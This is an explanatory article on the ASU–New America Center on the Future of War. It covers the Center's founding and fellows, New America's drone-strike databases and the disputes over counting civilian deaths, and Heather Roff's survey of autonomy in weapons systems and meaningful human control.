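# The ASU–New America Center on the Future of War and Its Work on Drones and Autonomous Weapons

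## How the partnership was founded and organized, 2014 to 2018

The Center on the Future of War was a research unit at Arizona State University (ASU), a large public university in the Phoenix area. ASU set it up in 2014 as its half of a partnership with New America, a nonpartisan think tank in Washington, D.C., to study how war was changing and what the changes meant for law, politics and society. The work continues under the Future Security Initiative (FSI), a larger body with the same two directors, which replaced the Center in mid-2023, according to FSI's *2023 Year in Review* (2023).

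### The launch in September 2014

ASU and New America launched the Future of War project on September 2, 2014, according to The State Press, ASU's student newspaper. ASU brought money, student researchers, and professors from fields as varied as aerospace engineering and religious studies. New America brought journalists, former officials, and an audience in Washington. Daniel Rothenberg, the ASU professor who co-directed the project, told the newspaper that scholars often fail to reach policymakers and the press. The partners planned seminars in Washington where ASU faculty would present their research to both groups.

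In the joint announcement, ASU News' *ASU partners with New America on Future of War*, ASU president Michael Crow spoke mostly about the university and said the project would cross disciplinary boundaries and connect scholarship to pressing moral and political problems. Anne-Marie Slaughter, New America's president and a former head of policy planning at the State Department, said American society still relied on legal and political categories that drew sharp and increasingly arbitrary lines between domestic and international matters, between states and other armed groups, and between war and crime. She also complained that only small circles of policy experts and military officials debated the question.

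In a war, soldiers may lawfully kill enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat, while police officers must normally try to arrest a criminal suspect. A member of a terrorist group living in a country with which the United States is not at war fits neither set of rules well. A government that wants to kill such a person has to argue that the rules of war apply.

The announcement listed several developments that had strained the old categories during almost a decade and a half of fighting: drones, global surveillance, armed groups that operate across borders, and the danger that small groups might acquire means of mass destruction. Peter Bergen, the other co-director, told The State Press that there was also no international understanding of when a cyberattack amounts to an act of war. He predicted that the project would "change the way that war is conducted" in the United States and elsewhere.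 For the first year, the announcement promised a national conference, white papers, articles, seminars and plans for new courses.

### Drones and autonomous weapons

The 2014 announcement mentioned drones but not autonomous weapons, which people often conflate with drones. By January 2016, a project description in ASU News (2016) included "the evolution of autonomous weapons systems" among the project's topics.

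The military drones that the United States used in 2014 had no one aboard and were operated by a crew on the ground. A pilot steered the aircraft over a satellite or radio link while a second operator controlled the cameras and other sensors. They watched the video and decided with their commanders whether a person or vehicle was a target before firing. The crew could be thousands of miles away, but a person still chose each target and when to attack it.

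Once people activate an autonomous weapon, it can use its own sensors to select and attack a target without anyone approving the shot. People still choose where and when to activate it and what kinds of object it may strike, but they may not know in advance which specific object it will attack. The definition includes weapons that don't fly, such as a ship's gun that detects and shoots down incoming missiles on its own.

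Drones are confused with autonomous weapons partly because they can be heavily automated. A drone may take off, follow a route and land by itself, but it is still a remotely operated weapon as long as a person orders each strike. Different software could turn the same aircraft into an autonomous weapon. Critics of drone strikes mostly ask whom a government may kill, in which countries, on what evidence and with how much secrecy. Autonomous weapons raise all of those questions, and also whether a machine should select human targets at all and who is responsible when it selects wrongly.

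### The project and the Center

The Future of War project was the joint venture, and a team of staff and fellows at New America managed it. The Center on the Future of War belonged to ASU alone and guided the university's side. Bergen and Rothenberg directed both, which is one reason people confuse the project with the center. The partners also used the names loosely. The 2014 announcement lists Rothenberg as co-director of the "project", while the printed program for Arizona State University's *Future of War 2016 Annual Conference* (2016) lists him as co-director of the "ASU/New America Future of War Program".

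The Center began in ASU's College of Liberal Arts and Sciences. In March 2017 it still reported to the college's dean, with support from the School of Politics and Global Studies, according to ASU News' *Center on the Future of War hones focus with new administration*. A later description is copied in *Center on the Future of War*, an entry in LittleSis, a public database of influential people and organizations. It says the Center is based in the School and supported by ASU's Office of the President. The copy is undated, so the year of the change is uncertain. By 2020, ASU President Michael Crow also sat on New America's board of directors.

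The public record shows that ASU gave money to the partnership, but not how much. ASU was already a donor to New America before the project began. SourceWatch's *New America Foundation* places it in the $250,000 to $999,999 band as of January 2013, a figure that covers its giving to New America in general. In September 2017, New America (2017) thanked ASU, along with several foundations and individuals, for supporting that year's fellows. Neither the launch announcement nor the 2017 ASU News profile gives a budget for the project or the Center.

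The Center's size is also hard to state, because most of the people it counted worked elsewhere. In 2017 its organizers cited more than 100 affiliated ASU faculty and three dozen national security experts at New America. The description in LittleSis gives "over ninety" faculty, and the Future Security Initiative's *People* page now gives over 150. These are all the organization's own counts, and affiliation could mean anything from running a research project to speaking at an event. The figures show the size of the Center's network, but a much smaller group did the daily work.

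According to the Center's website, Bergen and Rothenberg taught a course called "The Future of War" each spring, and the Center took on a few student researchers each year to help its faculty and fellows. The students worked on emerging military technologies, security in the Middle East and the social effects of the wars that followed September 11. On the Washington side, New America and ASU joined the news site Defense One in February 2015 to start a series of reporting, commentary and public databases called *What Is the Future of War?* (2015).

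### The directors and the founding team

Bergen is a journalist and CNN analyst who became known for writing about al-Qaeda. His books include *Manhunt*, on the ten-year search for Osama bin Laden. He was a vice president of New America when the project began and was also a professor of practice at ASU, a title universities give to people on the basis of their professional work.

Rothenberg, an anthropologist with a doctorate from the University of Chicago, came from human rights research. He had run human rights and rule-of-law projects in Afghanistan, Iraq, Central Africa and Latin America, some of which gathered thousands of first-person accounts from victims of atrocities, according to New America's *Daniel Rothenberg*. One of his books, *Memory of Silence*, presents the report of Guatemala's truth commission in English. The two men had already worked together as editors of *Drone Wars*,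 a collection published a few months after the launch.

Neither director was a technologist, and the same was true of most of the 24 people on the founding team. Lawyers, reporters and counterinsurgency advisers outnumbered engineers. Several members worked on cybersecurity or internet policy, but three stood closest to robotics and military hardware:

- P. W. Singer, a strategist at New America, had written *Wired for War*, a book on military robots. Singer had earlier worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense and founded a center on security and intelligence at the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, according to The Cipher Brief.
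- Werner Dahm, an ASU professor of aerospace and mechanical engineering, had been chief scientist of the U.S. Air Force and directed ASU's Security and Defense Systems Initiative.
- Brad Allenby, who held ASU posts in both engineering and law, was founding chair of a consortium on emerging technologies, military operations and national security.

The founding list therefore included people with real technical knowledge, mostly from ASU. But being listed did not commit anyone to particular research, and the announcement assigned no projects to Dahm or Allenby.

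### The fellowship

Much of the partnership's output came from fellows. ASU supported some of the places, called ASU Future of War Fellowships, in the fellows program that New America had run since 1999. New America selected the fellows. For the class that began in September 2017, it chose 13 people from more than 500 applicants, and three of the 13 held ASU fellowships. Fellows served for one or two years, some full-time and some alongside another job (New America, 2015). Each pursued their own project, usually a book, though films and long-form journalism also qualified. New America now describes the money as "unrestricted", meaning it is not tied to particular expenses. Its 2015 and 2017 announcements do not give the size of a grant.

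Bergen co-directed the project that ASU was paying for and also ran the program through which New America chose the fellows. He took charge of New America's whole fellows program with the class of 2015, according to the Benton Institute's *The Next Class of New America Fellows*, and still ran it in 2017. Rothenberg was himself a fellow in the class of 2015, and the following September New America renewed his place as an ASU Future of War Fellow.

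The center had two kinds of fellow. The FSI's staff page lists five "Founding Future of War Senior Fellows", all of whom started in 2014: Singer, the law professor Rosa Brooks, the counterinsurgency specialist David Kilcullen, the former White House Iraq director Douglas Ollivant and the military reporter Tom Ricks. They stayed three to five years. The other fellows joined in annual classes. New America names each class after the year it finishes, so the class of 2016 began work in September 2015.

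| Class | ASU Future of War Fellow | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Shane Harris | Reporting on national security and cyberwar |
| 2016 | David Wood | Book on moral injury among veterans |
| 2016 | Scott Silverstone | Book on preventive war and the British and French response to Germany in the 1930s |
| 2017 | Azmat Khan | Reporting on the uncounted costs of American airstrikes |
| 2018 | Greg Barker | Documentary on President Obama's foreign policy team |
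| 2018 | Joshua Geltzer | Book on social media, search engines and security |
| 2018 | Azadeh Moaveni | Book on women and the Islamic State |
| 2018 | George Packer | Second fellowship year, after one as an Eric & Wendy Schmidt Fellow |

Four more writers, Iona Craig, Jill Filipovic, Jonathan Katz and Suki Kim, held the title in the academic year 2018–19.

The lists of fellows disagree in places. In September 2015 New America announced Silverstone, a professor at West Point, as Carnegie Fellow. New America's *Previous Classes* lists him as an ASU fellow in the class of 2016, while the FSI dates his ASU fellowship to 2016–17. He may have spent a first year funded by Carnegie and a second funded by ASU, since Packer changed sponsors the same way. The FSI lists Harris as an ASU fellow, but New America's list of the class of 2015 gives no sponsors.

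Brooks's work comes closest to the argument that Slaughter made at the launch. She had advised the Pentagon's policy chief from 2009 to 2011 and had already held another New America fellowship, in 2013 or 2014 (New America's pages give different years). As a senior fellow from 2014 to 2017, she wrote about the changing role of the military and the need to rethink the laws of war, according to New America's page *Rosa Brooks*. Her book from this period, *How Everything Became War and the Military Became Everything* (2016), argues that as the United States treats more and more threats as war, it gives more and more tasks to its armed forces. She had started the book before the fellowship could have shaped it much. Just Security, a national security law site, announced it under a slightly different title in the week of the launch, in a notice called *Welcome to the Future of War project!*

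Wood had reported on the military since 1977 and had won a Pulitzer Prize in 2012 for a series on severely wounded veterans. His fellowship project was on moral injury, the lasting distress of people who have done, witnessed or failed to prevent something that violates their sense of right and wrong. The book came out in 2016, and in January 2017 he opened the Center's spring lecture series in Arizona with a talk on it. He took questions from ASU students, who he said were not afraid to challenge him. The arrangement's designers had intended Washington writers to finish books and then discuss them with students, much as Wood did.

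On its *ASU Future Security Fellows* page, New America credits the fellowship with supporting Khan's "Pulitzer Prize winning reporting" on the toll of U.S. airstrikes and Barker's film *The Final Year*. Khan won the Pulitzer in 2022, five years after her fellowship ended, so the fellowship can have been only one of several sources of support. Barker's film premiered in Toronto in early September 2017, a week before New America announced his class, so the fellowship could have helped with the film's release but not its production.

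The program began with drones at the top of its list, but its annual fellows wrote little about weapons. Khan's reporting on airstrikes came closest, and none of the projects in the table was about autonomous weapons. Heather Roff, who surveyed such weapons at ASU's separate Global Security Initiative, also held a Future of War fellowship at New America, but neither institution lists her among its past fellows.

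## Drone research: the strike databases and the book Drone Wars

New America began counting American drone strikes before it partnered with ASU. Peter Bergen and his colleague Katherine Tiedemann started the count in 2009, when the CIA was attacking al-Qaeda and the Taliban in Pakistan's tribal areas and officials rarely discussed the strikes in public. That June, in *The Drone War*, Bergen and Tiedemann (2009) described the campaign as essentially a program of assassination and complained that Congress had hardly investigated whether it was legal or effective. A counterterrorism website had published figures before they did, and their analysis cited those figures, according to Long War Journal's *Predators, Taliban, and civilians*.

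In *An Analysis of U.S. Drone Strikes in Pakistan, 2004-2010*, Bergen suggested that a clearer picture of the strikes' drawbacks and benefits might make the program less controversial among Pakistanis.

### How New America counted deaths

Bergen explained the method to a Senate subcommittee in April 2013, in testimony titled *Drone Wars*, like the later book (Bergen 2013). He listed 16 news organizations whose reports New America used, including the three big wire services, American and British newspapers, the BBC, CNN and five Pakistani outlets. Most of these organizations got their information from villagers and from Pakistani intelligence, security and local government officials.

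For each strike, researchers collected the reports, recorded how many people had died, and sorted the dead into three groups:

- Militants, if at least two reports called them militants.
- Civilians, if at least two reports called them civilians.
- Unknown, if the reports contradicted one another so badly that the researchers did not want to use either label.

Outlets often gave different death tolls for the same strike, so New America kept a low and a high figure and published its totals as ranges. By mid-April 2013, it estimated that drone strikes had killed 2,003 to 3,321 people in Pakistan since 2004. The width of a range reflects how much the news reports disagreed and is not a statistical margin of error. Even a narrow range could be wrong if every outlet repeated the same incorrect number.

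A strike on December 31, 2009 shows how news reports became a database entry. CNN reported two dead and three injured, and said it was unclear whether any of them were militants. Agence France-Presse reported three dead and called them militants, but said their identity was not yet known. Bergen and Tiedemann entered two to five al-Qaeda or Taliban deaths, and "unknown" for any others. The low figure is CNN's, but neither report gives five deaths, so the high figure may come from another outlet or from adding CNN's injured to its dead.

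Duck of Minerva, a political science blog that traced this entry, objected that New America was treating "militant" as the default and should have listed all two to five deaths as status unknown. The objection seems fair, because only one of these two reports called the dead militants, and that would not have been enough under the rule Bergen described in 2013.

The database was more reliable on well-known leaders. Bergen told the senators that at least two credible news sources had confirmed the deaths of 55 militant leaders in Pakistan, about 2 percent of everyone killed there. About a third of the strikes under President George W. Bush had killed a leader, compared with less than 13 percent under President Obama. Obama had said in 2012 that the United States used drones only against people it could not capture before they moved ahead with a plot against the country. Bergen argued that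 the real threshold was clearly far lower, because most of the dead were low-level fighters with no capacity for such plots. His argument doesn't depend much on the exact number of civilians killed, although even reports of dead leaders sometimes turned out to be false.

### The dispute over civilian deaths

*Counting Drone Strike Deaths* (Grut and Shah 2012), a report for the Human Rights Clinic at Columbia Law School, checked three trackers' counts of civilian deaths from drone strikes in Pakistan in 2011. Grut and Shah reread the sources that New America, the Long War Journal and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a nonprofit newsroom in London, had cited for every reported strike that year. They found reports of 72 to 155 civilian deaths, with 52 of the dead identified by name. New America had counted three to nine civilian deaths, the Long War Journal 30, and the Bureau 68 to 157.

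Part of the gap came from the Bureau's longer list of sources, which included its own researchers in Waziristan, where most of the strikes took place. But the trackers had also left out some figures from outlets on their own lists, and New America and the Long War Journal had not always updated an entry when an outlet revised its death toll. One limit of the recount is that if reports disagreed about whether five dead people were civilians, Grut and Shah counted zero to five civilians and zero to five militants. They stressed that they were counting credible reports of civilian deaths, and did not claim to know the true number.

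Their broader criticism was of the press reports themselves. Foreign correspondents could rarely enter the tribal areas, so several outlets often relied on the same few local journalists, who in turn relied on unnamed Pakistani officials. The press had described 330 to 575 people as militants in 2011, and anonymous officials were the only source for that label for 100 to 219 of them. This seriously weakens the two-report rule, because two newspapers quoting the same official would satisfy it without providing independent evidence. News stories then cited the trackers' totals, which made the totals look more solid than they were.

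Bergen declined an interview in July 2012, writing that New America published all its data and that any questions "should be answered by what is on the site." In August, Jennifer Rowland, a New America researcher, asked for the findings in writing but sent no comments on them. Late that month, New America changed how it recorded its data and revised some of the entries that the clinic had questioned. It also added a strike it had missed, on October 26, 2011, which reportedly killed 13 to 22 people.

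By the time Bergen testified the following April, New America's civilian count for 2011 had risen from 3–9 to 56–64. The new minimum equals the number of civilians Grut and Shah considered strongly identified, though this may be a coincidence. The table compares the revised figures with the Bureau's. The Bureau's numbers for 2010 and 2011 come from World Politics Review's *Policy Debate Over Drone Strikes Muddied by Competing Data*, and the rest come from Bergen's testimony.

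| Deaths in Pakistan | New America: civilians | New America: unknown | Bureau: civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 16–21 | 38–50 | 84–193 |
| 2011 | 56–64 | 31–36 | 52–146 |
| 2012 | 5 | 19–31 | 7–42 |
| 2004 to mid-April 2013 | 261–305 | 200–330 | 411–884 |

New America's and the Bureau's counts of civilian deaths now overlap for 2011 but are still far apart for 2010. Grut and Shah had checked only 2011, and New America may never have reviewed 2010 as carefully. It recorded 122 strikes in 2010 and 73 in 2011, but far fewer civilian deaths in 2010. Some of the difference is probably real, since one strike in March 2011 killed an unusually large number of civilians. Still, even if every unknown person killed in 2010 was a civilian, New America's total would be only 54 to 71, below the Bureau's minimum.

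In July 2016, the US government reported that 473 strikes outside active war zones from January 2009 through 2015 had killed 64 to 116 civilians. It did not break the deaths down by country, so nobody could compare its figures directly with the counts for Pakistan. But New America's count, which is fairly low for an independent one, was 143 to 170 civilians killed in Pakistan alone from 2009 through 2012, more than the government's maximum for all the countries over seven years.

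The Council on Foreign Relations' *Questioning Obama's Drone Deaths Data* used figures from New America and other trackers to put civilian deaths at 474 in about 578 strikes, though that tally also included the Bush years and the first half of 2016. For Yemen, Common Dreams' *Obama's Secret Wars* (2016) gave a likely toll of 124 civilians and said that New America's tallies were similar. Officials had surveillance video and intelligence that reporters lacked, but according to press reports that Bergen cited, they also counted any man of military age in the target area as a militant. New America did not use that definition.

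### The book *Drone Wars*

ASU and New America began working together on drones in 2010, according to the Center on the Future of War, and held a conference the next year. This led to *Drone Wars: Transforming Conflict, Law, and Policy*, which Bergen and Rothenberg edited and Cambridge University Press published in late 2014. Bergen and Rowland contributed a chapter on the strike data. The editors also invited Naureen Shah, who had worked on the Columbia recount. In "A Move within the Shadows," Shah asks whether moving drone strikes from the CIA to the military's Joint Special Operations Command would improve policy.

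The contributors disagreed about the law. Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the Air Force, argued in "This Is Not War by Machine" that people make the decisions in a drone strike and that the ordinary law of war can govern them. Brad Allenby, the ASU professor of engineering and law on the Center's founding team, thought that current law was inadequate for technologies that change this fast. Rosa Brooks argued that most of the usual complaints about drones, such as killing from a distance, apply to other weapons too. She was more worried that drones make force seem easy to use and tempt governments to use it more often and in more places.

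Other chapters described drones from the ground. The reporter David Rohde, whom the Taliban held captive for seven months, wrote about how much his guards feared drones. Bergen had cited Rohde's account in Senate testimony as evidence that the strikes were hurting militant groups. Michael Waltz, a Special Forces officer who later became President Trump's national security adviser, wrote about using drones in combat. Sarah Holewinski, who ran an organization that works to protect civilians in war, argued that the public could not judge official claims about civilian deaths without knowing more about the program.

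Werner Dahm, the former Air Force chief scientist, contributed a forecast of drone technology over the next ten years. But most of the book is about remotely operated aircraft and the people who use them. The Center says its drone project later expanded to the regulation of autonomous weapons.

### Which countries and groups have drones

New America also tracked the spread of drones through a project called World of Drones. The Center describes it as covering military drone development in more than 80 countries, but many of those countries had no armed drones. On the project's civilian side, a New America press release announced databases of civil drone use and of drone regulations around the world.

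According to Fortune's *These Countries Have Armed Drones* (2016), New America listed ten countries with armed drones in 2015: the United States, Britain, China, Israel, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq, Nigeria, Somalia and South Africa. It also listed two armed groups, Hamas and Hezbollah. By October 2017 its count had reached 28 countries besides the United States, according to The Washington Times (2017).

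Some of that growth came from New America learning about older programs. The 2015 list omitted North Korea, for example, but the 2017 list included it and dated its deployment of armed drones to 2012. The 2017 total also included countries that had built or bought armed drones, whether or not they had used them in combat.

New America published a separate list of armed groups with drones in 2018 and updated its list of countries in 2019. The British research group Drone Wars UK has a more recent list, *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026), which it updated in November 2026. MALE (medium-altitude, long-endurance) drones are large, reusable aircraft such as the American Reaper. Lists of these drones now cover less of the subject, because small drones that destroy themselves in the attack have become common since 2023, particularly in Ukraine. In 2025, Future Security Initiative faculty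 and fellows applied for money to study how armed groups use drones, according to the initiative's *2025 Annual Report* (2025).

### The databases in 2025 and 2026

The Pakistan database is now mainly a historical record. It lists 48 strikes under Bush, 353 under Obama and 13 under Trump, with none since mid-2018, according to New York Times figures in New America's *Quietly, Pakistan Wages a Deadly Drone Campaign Inside Its Own Borders* (2025).

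Strikes in Yemen in 2017 showed how much a count based on news reports can miss. That December, US Central Command announced that it had carried out at least 120 strikes there that year. New America's *The Drones in Pakistan Are Silent* (2018) acknowledges that the organization had found specific reports of only 48 operations. Without the military's total, the published data would have shown a decline from the 56 strikes New America counted in 2012, although the number had more than doubled.

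New America still updates its database on Somalia, where the United States is fighting the al-Qaeda affiliate al-Shabaab and a smaller branch of the Islamic State. The database covers drone strikes, ground raids and attacks by crewed aircraft. Much of the information now comes from US Africa Command (AFRICOM), which runs the campaign, but New America adds strikes that only local or regional media have reported.

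The entry for February 1, 2025 took more than a month to settle. AFRICOM's first press release said that airstrikes had killed "multiple" Islamic State members and harmed no civilians. Two weeks later it put the number killed at about 14. It had used several aircraft and munitions, so an outsider might reasonably have counted several strikes. In March, AFRICOM told New America that it counted the operation as one strike because it traditionally counts by target, according to New America's *How Many Strikes Has AFRICOM Declared in Somalia in 2025?* (2025).

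After further questions, AFRICOM gave a death toll for every strike it had declared in the first three months of 2025. New America's *AFRICOM Provides Death Tolls for 2025 Strikes* (2025) reports a total of about 76 fighters and no civilians killed in 14 strikes. One operation on March 25 killed 35 of them. These figures are more precise than the old ranges for Pakistan, but they are AFRICOM's assessments of its own strikes.

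AFRICOM stopped sharing casualty estimates later in 2025. That November, American strikes killed 12 civilians, eight of them children, in the town of Jamaame, according to a Guardian investigation cited by DeCamp (2026) in *US Announces Its 91st Airstrike of the Year in Somalia*. New America's *Half a Year Without a Strike on ISIS-Somalia?* itself raises the question of whether AFRICOM's numbers can be trusted.

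In 2025, New America counted 126 operations in Somalia and nearly 200 militants killed. The Council on Foreign Relations used these figures in a guide to Trump's military actions, according to New America's *A Guide to Trump’s Second-Term Military Strikes and Actions* (2026). Semafor's *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* used the same data to count 144 strikes in the first year of Trump's second term, which runs into January 2026. The Atlantic and Al Jazeera also cited the database, as did Small Wars Journal's *Somalia’s Endless War* (2026), which praised it for making a largely undeclared war visible. The journal has been part of ASU since 2024, so its praise is not an outside endorsement.

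The campaign has continued at a similar pace. By December 3, 2026, AFRICOM had acknowledged 106 strikes for the year, and New America's tally implied at least 112, according to *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026), an article on the anti-war news site Antiwar.com. Even the higher number may be too low. DeCamp also cites a Guardian report from the same week that the United States had been coordinating with the United Arab Emirates on drone strikes that had killed civilians in northeastern Somalia.

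## Heather Roff's survey of autonomous weapons, 2015 to 2018

The strike databases and most of *Drone Wars* dealt with aircraft whose crews choose the targets. ASU's survey of autonomous weapons came from outside the Center. Its author, the political theorist Heather Roff, was a research scientist at ASU's Global Security Initiative (GSI) from 2015 to 2017. Roff's CV also lists a research post at Oxford in those years.

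The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, funded the survey. Kumar's *AI Researcher Heather Roff* (2016) reports that the institute recommended a grant of $136,918 from a program funded by Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project. ASU received the grant and partnered with Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons and civilian harm. When the survey came out in September 2016, Popular Science's *Autonomous Weapons Are Already Here* described it as a GSI study.

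The Center's claim to the survey rests on Roff's nonresident Future of War fellowship at New America, which ran from 2016 to 2018. The research was already under way by April 2016, when a paper from the project listed Roff only as a cybersecurity fellow at New America. *Are we entering an age of killer robots?* (2016), an ASU News interview from that month, mentions GSI and Oxford but not the Center. The clearest link to the Center is an article on killer robots that Roff wrote for Wired in September 2016 with P. W. Singer, one of the Future of War project's founding fellows. The Center can claim an association with Roff later in the work, but GSI employed her and the Future of Life Institute paid for the survey.

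### What it means to "select" a target

The Pentagon's 2012 Directive 3000.09 defines a weapon as autonomous if it can "select and engage targets" by itself after someone has switched it on. The definition covers weapons that a person supervises and can override. Roff told Kumar that nobody really knows what "select" means, and asked whether it might just mean "detect".

A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles uses radar to track fast objects and fires at those that match its settings. If this counts as the machine selecting each target, armed forces have had autonomous weapons for decades. But one could also say that the crew selected a class of targets when they switched the gun on, and that the machine only detects members of that class. By that interpretation, armed forces had very few autonomous weapons in 2016.

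*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen 2017), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), collected several other definitions, some of which lead to opposite conclusions about the ship's gun. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts searching, detecting, identifying and tracking as parts of selecting, so the gun qualifies. The British defense ministry required an autonomous system to understand "higher-level" intent and choose its own course of action, which would exclude the gun and probably every other weapon then in service.

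The Pentagon revised its directive in 2023 but kept the word "select", according to Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to the British Parliament. In 2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive again, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

Diplomats had the same problem in Geneva, where they had been discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons considered indiscriminate or excessively harmful. In three years of informal meetings, they typically cited the same two or three deployed weapons. One was the Israeli Harpy, which circles over an area looking for radar signals and dives onto the transmitter. Another was an American gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. But Horowitz and Scharre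 (2015) had found that at least 30 countries had defensive weapons that could fire autonomously under human supervision. The ICRC asked for better data on weapons in use and in development, and Roff set out to provide some.

### How Roff coded the weapons

Roff compiled a list of 284 deployed weapons systems from public sources. She took the five largest arms-exporting countries (the United States, Russia, China, Germany and France), identified their major manufacturers, and looked at which of those companies' weapons were in service in their home countries. She coded each system on about 20 variables, such as navigation, homing and target identification, mostly as present or absent.

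*Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*, an undated slide deck by Roff and Moyes, counts 256 systems "to date", so it probably describes an earlier version of the survey. The percentages it lists beside the five countries add up to only 73. They are almost certainly shares of world arms exports, not of the dataset, because they exactly match SIPRI's export figures for 2010–14. The other 27 percent would then be all other countries' exports, not unexplained weapons in the survey.

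Roff combined the main variables into three indices, each a weighted sum with a maximum of 1. Self-mobility covers movement, self-direction finding and identifying targets, and self-determination decisions, plans and learning.

The table applies Roff's variables to a simple heat-seeking missile as an illustration. A fighter pilot picks out an enemy aircraft, points the missile at it, waits for the missile's sensor to lock onto the engine's heat, and fires. The missile then steers itself toward the heat. The table weights every variable equally because the slides do not list Roff's weights.

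| Index | Variables | What the missile can do | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-mobility | Mobility, persistence, navigation, homing | Move and home | 2 of 4, or 0.5 |
| Self-direction | Target identification, image discrimination, target ranking, acquiring a target, "Weapon Multi" (which the slides do not explain) | Acquire a target | 1 of 5, or 0.2 |
| Self-determination | Engagement decision, automatic sharing of communications, goal setting, changing its own goals, learning | None of these | 0 of 5, or 0 |

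A more advanced missile that could also identify targets, compare their images and rank them would score 0.8 on self-direction, but still 0 on self-determination if a person decided when to attack. The Pentagon puts homing munitions in a single "semi-autonomous" category. Roff's method distinguishes the simple missile from the advanced one without requiring anyone to decide first whether either is autonomous.

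Roff's method breaks the argument about "select" into smaller disagreements that are easier to see, but it doesn't settle them. The sensor locks on only after the pilot has pointed it at an aircraft, so another coder could reasonably say that the pilot acquired the target and enter a zero.

### What the survey found

Homing was the earliest of the targeting technologies and had become widespread. It predates the 1960s, when press coverage said it began. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021), the US Navy used a homing torpedo called Fido in the Second World War and a radar-guided glide bomb in 1945, and the heat-seeking AIM-9 missile first saw combat in 1958.

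Most "smart" weapons scored high on self-mobility and self-direction, but few if any could set their own goals. Roff expected this to change. She saw more novelty in communication and target identification, including telling friend from foe, than in the hardware, and she expected militaries to give their systems "more things and vaguer tasks". A system with a vague task needs some ability to plan and adapt, which the third index measures.

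Popular Science used the destruction of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 to show the limits of homing. The crew of a Buk missile launcher may have mistaken the airliner for a military transport. The missile could find a large aircraft but was much worse at telling one kind from another, so it could not have corrected such a mistake. A person decided to fire, and a low autonomy score would not have made the weapon safe.

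Some readers took more from the survey than it could support. Rosenzweig (2016), in *AI on the Battlefield*, summarized its conclusion as a "yes" to whether AI was destined to replace humans in battle. He quoted a Defense One report that the US military used AI more often to replace operators than to help them, though the article also compared the smartest weapons to insects. A homing missile replaces a gunner who would otherwise steer it, but someone still decides to fire it. A list of capabilities can't show how often commanders have given up that decision.

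### The survey's limits and SIPRI's count

Roff used only public information, and weapons makers have reasons to exaggerate what their products can do and to keep the details secret. She and Richard Moyes of Article 36 acknowledged in their April 2016 paper that much of what people knew about autonomous weapons was classified or speculative.

The coding also records what a weapon can do, not how armed forces use it. A gun always fired by hand gets the same code as one left on automatic if both have an automatic mode. This matters most for air defenses, since Boulanin and Verbruggen found that crews supervised these systems and meant them to fire autonomously only when people would be too slow to react.

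The choice of countries is a more surprising weakness. Israel was not among the five, so under the rule Roff described, the survey would leave out the Harpy, one of the few weapons the diplomats kept mentioning. It would also leave out South Korea's robotic sentry guns and anything made in Britain. According to the grant summary, the data would cover "existing and emerging" weapons, but the survey covered only deployed ones, so Roff's remarks about the future were extrapolations.

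SIPRI published its own dataset in November 2017. Boulanin and Verbruggen tried to find at least three independent sources for each system, though they often could not, and used a color code to show how reliable the information was.

| | Roff, 2016 | SIPRI, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 284 | 381 |
| Countries | 5 | 12, including Israel, South Korea and Britain |
| Stage | Deployed | 225 fully developed, 131 in development, 11 canceled, 14 unknown |
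| Armed or unarmed | Weapons only | 175 armed, 195 unarmed, 11 unclear |
| Guided missiles and torpedoes | Included | Excluded |

The difference between 284 and 381 therefore can't be used to judge whether autonomous weapons were spreading. More than half of SIPRI's systems were unarmed, and the homing missiles important in Roff's survey are mostly missing from SIPRI's. Neither total is a count of autonomous weapons. SIPRI found 154 systems in which autonomy supported at least part of targeting, which might only mean tracking an object that a person had chosen.

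Roff and SIPRI agreed on the more important point, that it is better to ask which functions a weapon performs by itself than whether the whole weapon is autonomous. SIPRI's results on attack weapons were also compatible with Roff's. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that loitering weapons, such as the Harpy, were the only offensive weapons known to find and attack targets autonomously, within limits that people set in advance.

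### Meaningful human control

The other half of Roff's project was about how much control people should keep. Article 36 had coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks". In *Key elements of meaningful human control*, Moyes (2016) acknowledged that other groups and governments had used the phrase in different ways.

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, tried to give the phrase some content before the April 2016 talks in Geneva. They started from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. And a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer tells them to, without understanding the situation, isn't really in control either. Roff and Moyes then proposed four elements of control:

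- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the place where it will operate.
- A person acts while that information is still current, and someone or something can intervene in time.
- People are accountable for what happens.

Roff and Moyes wanted these elements built in through design and training before a war, applied during attacks, and enforced afterward. The law of war requires those who "plan or decide upon" an attack to take precautions to protect civilians. From this they inferred their most demanding requirement, that a person must make a legal judgment about each attack, at the tactical level. By their reasoning, a general's approval of a whole campaign is not enough, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next without a new human order.

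This rule depends on what counts as one attack. Roff and Moyes admitted that the law doesn't say how far apart the targets may be or how long an attack may last. If a government called a week of strikes across a province a single attack, one approval could cover all of them. They saw this as a reason for a separate requirement for human control, because a promise to obey the law would mean little if governments could stretch its terms. But that requirement also uses the word "attack", so it would do little to constrain governments without limits on time and area.

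Roff also disliked the military's assurance that a human would always be "in the loop". She told Kumar it was unhelpful and might be "hindering our ability to think about what's wrong with autonomous systems". People will always decide to use these weapons, so there is always a human in some loop, and pointing this out doesn't tell us what that person knew or could still change.

Roff had taken a public position on the weapons she surveyed. She had told ASU News that autonomous weapons could protect soldiers, save money and operate where the enemy jams communications, but that the dangers, including an arms race and accidental escalation, outweighed these benefits.

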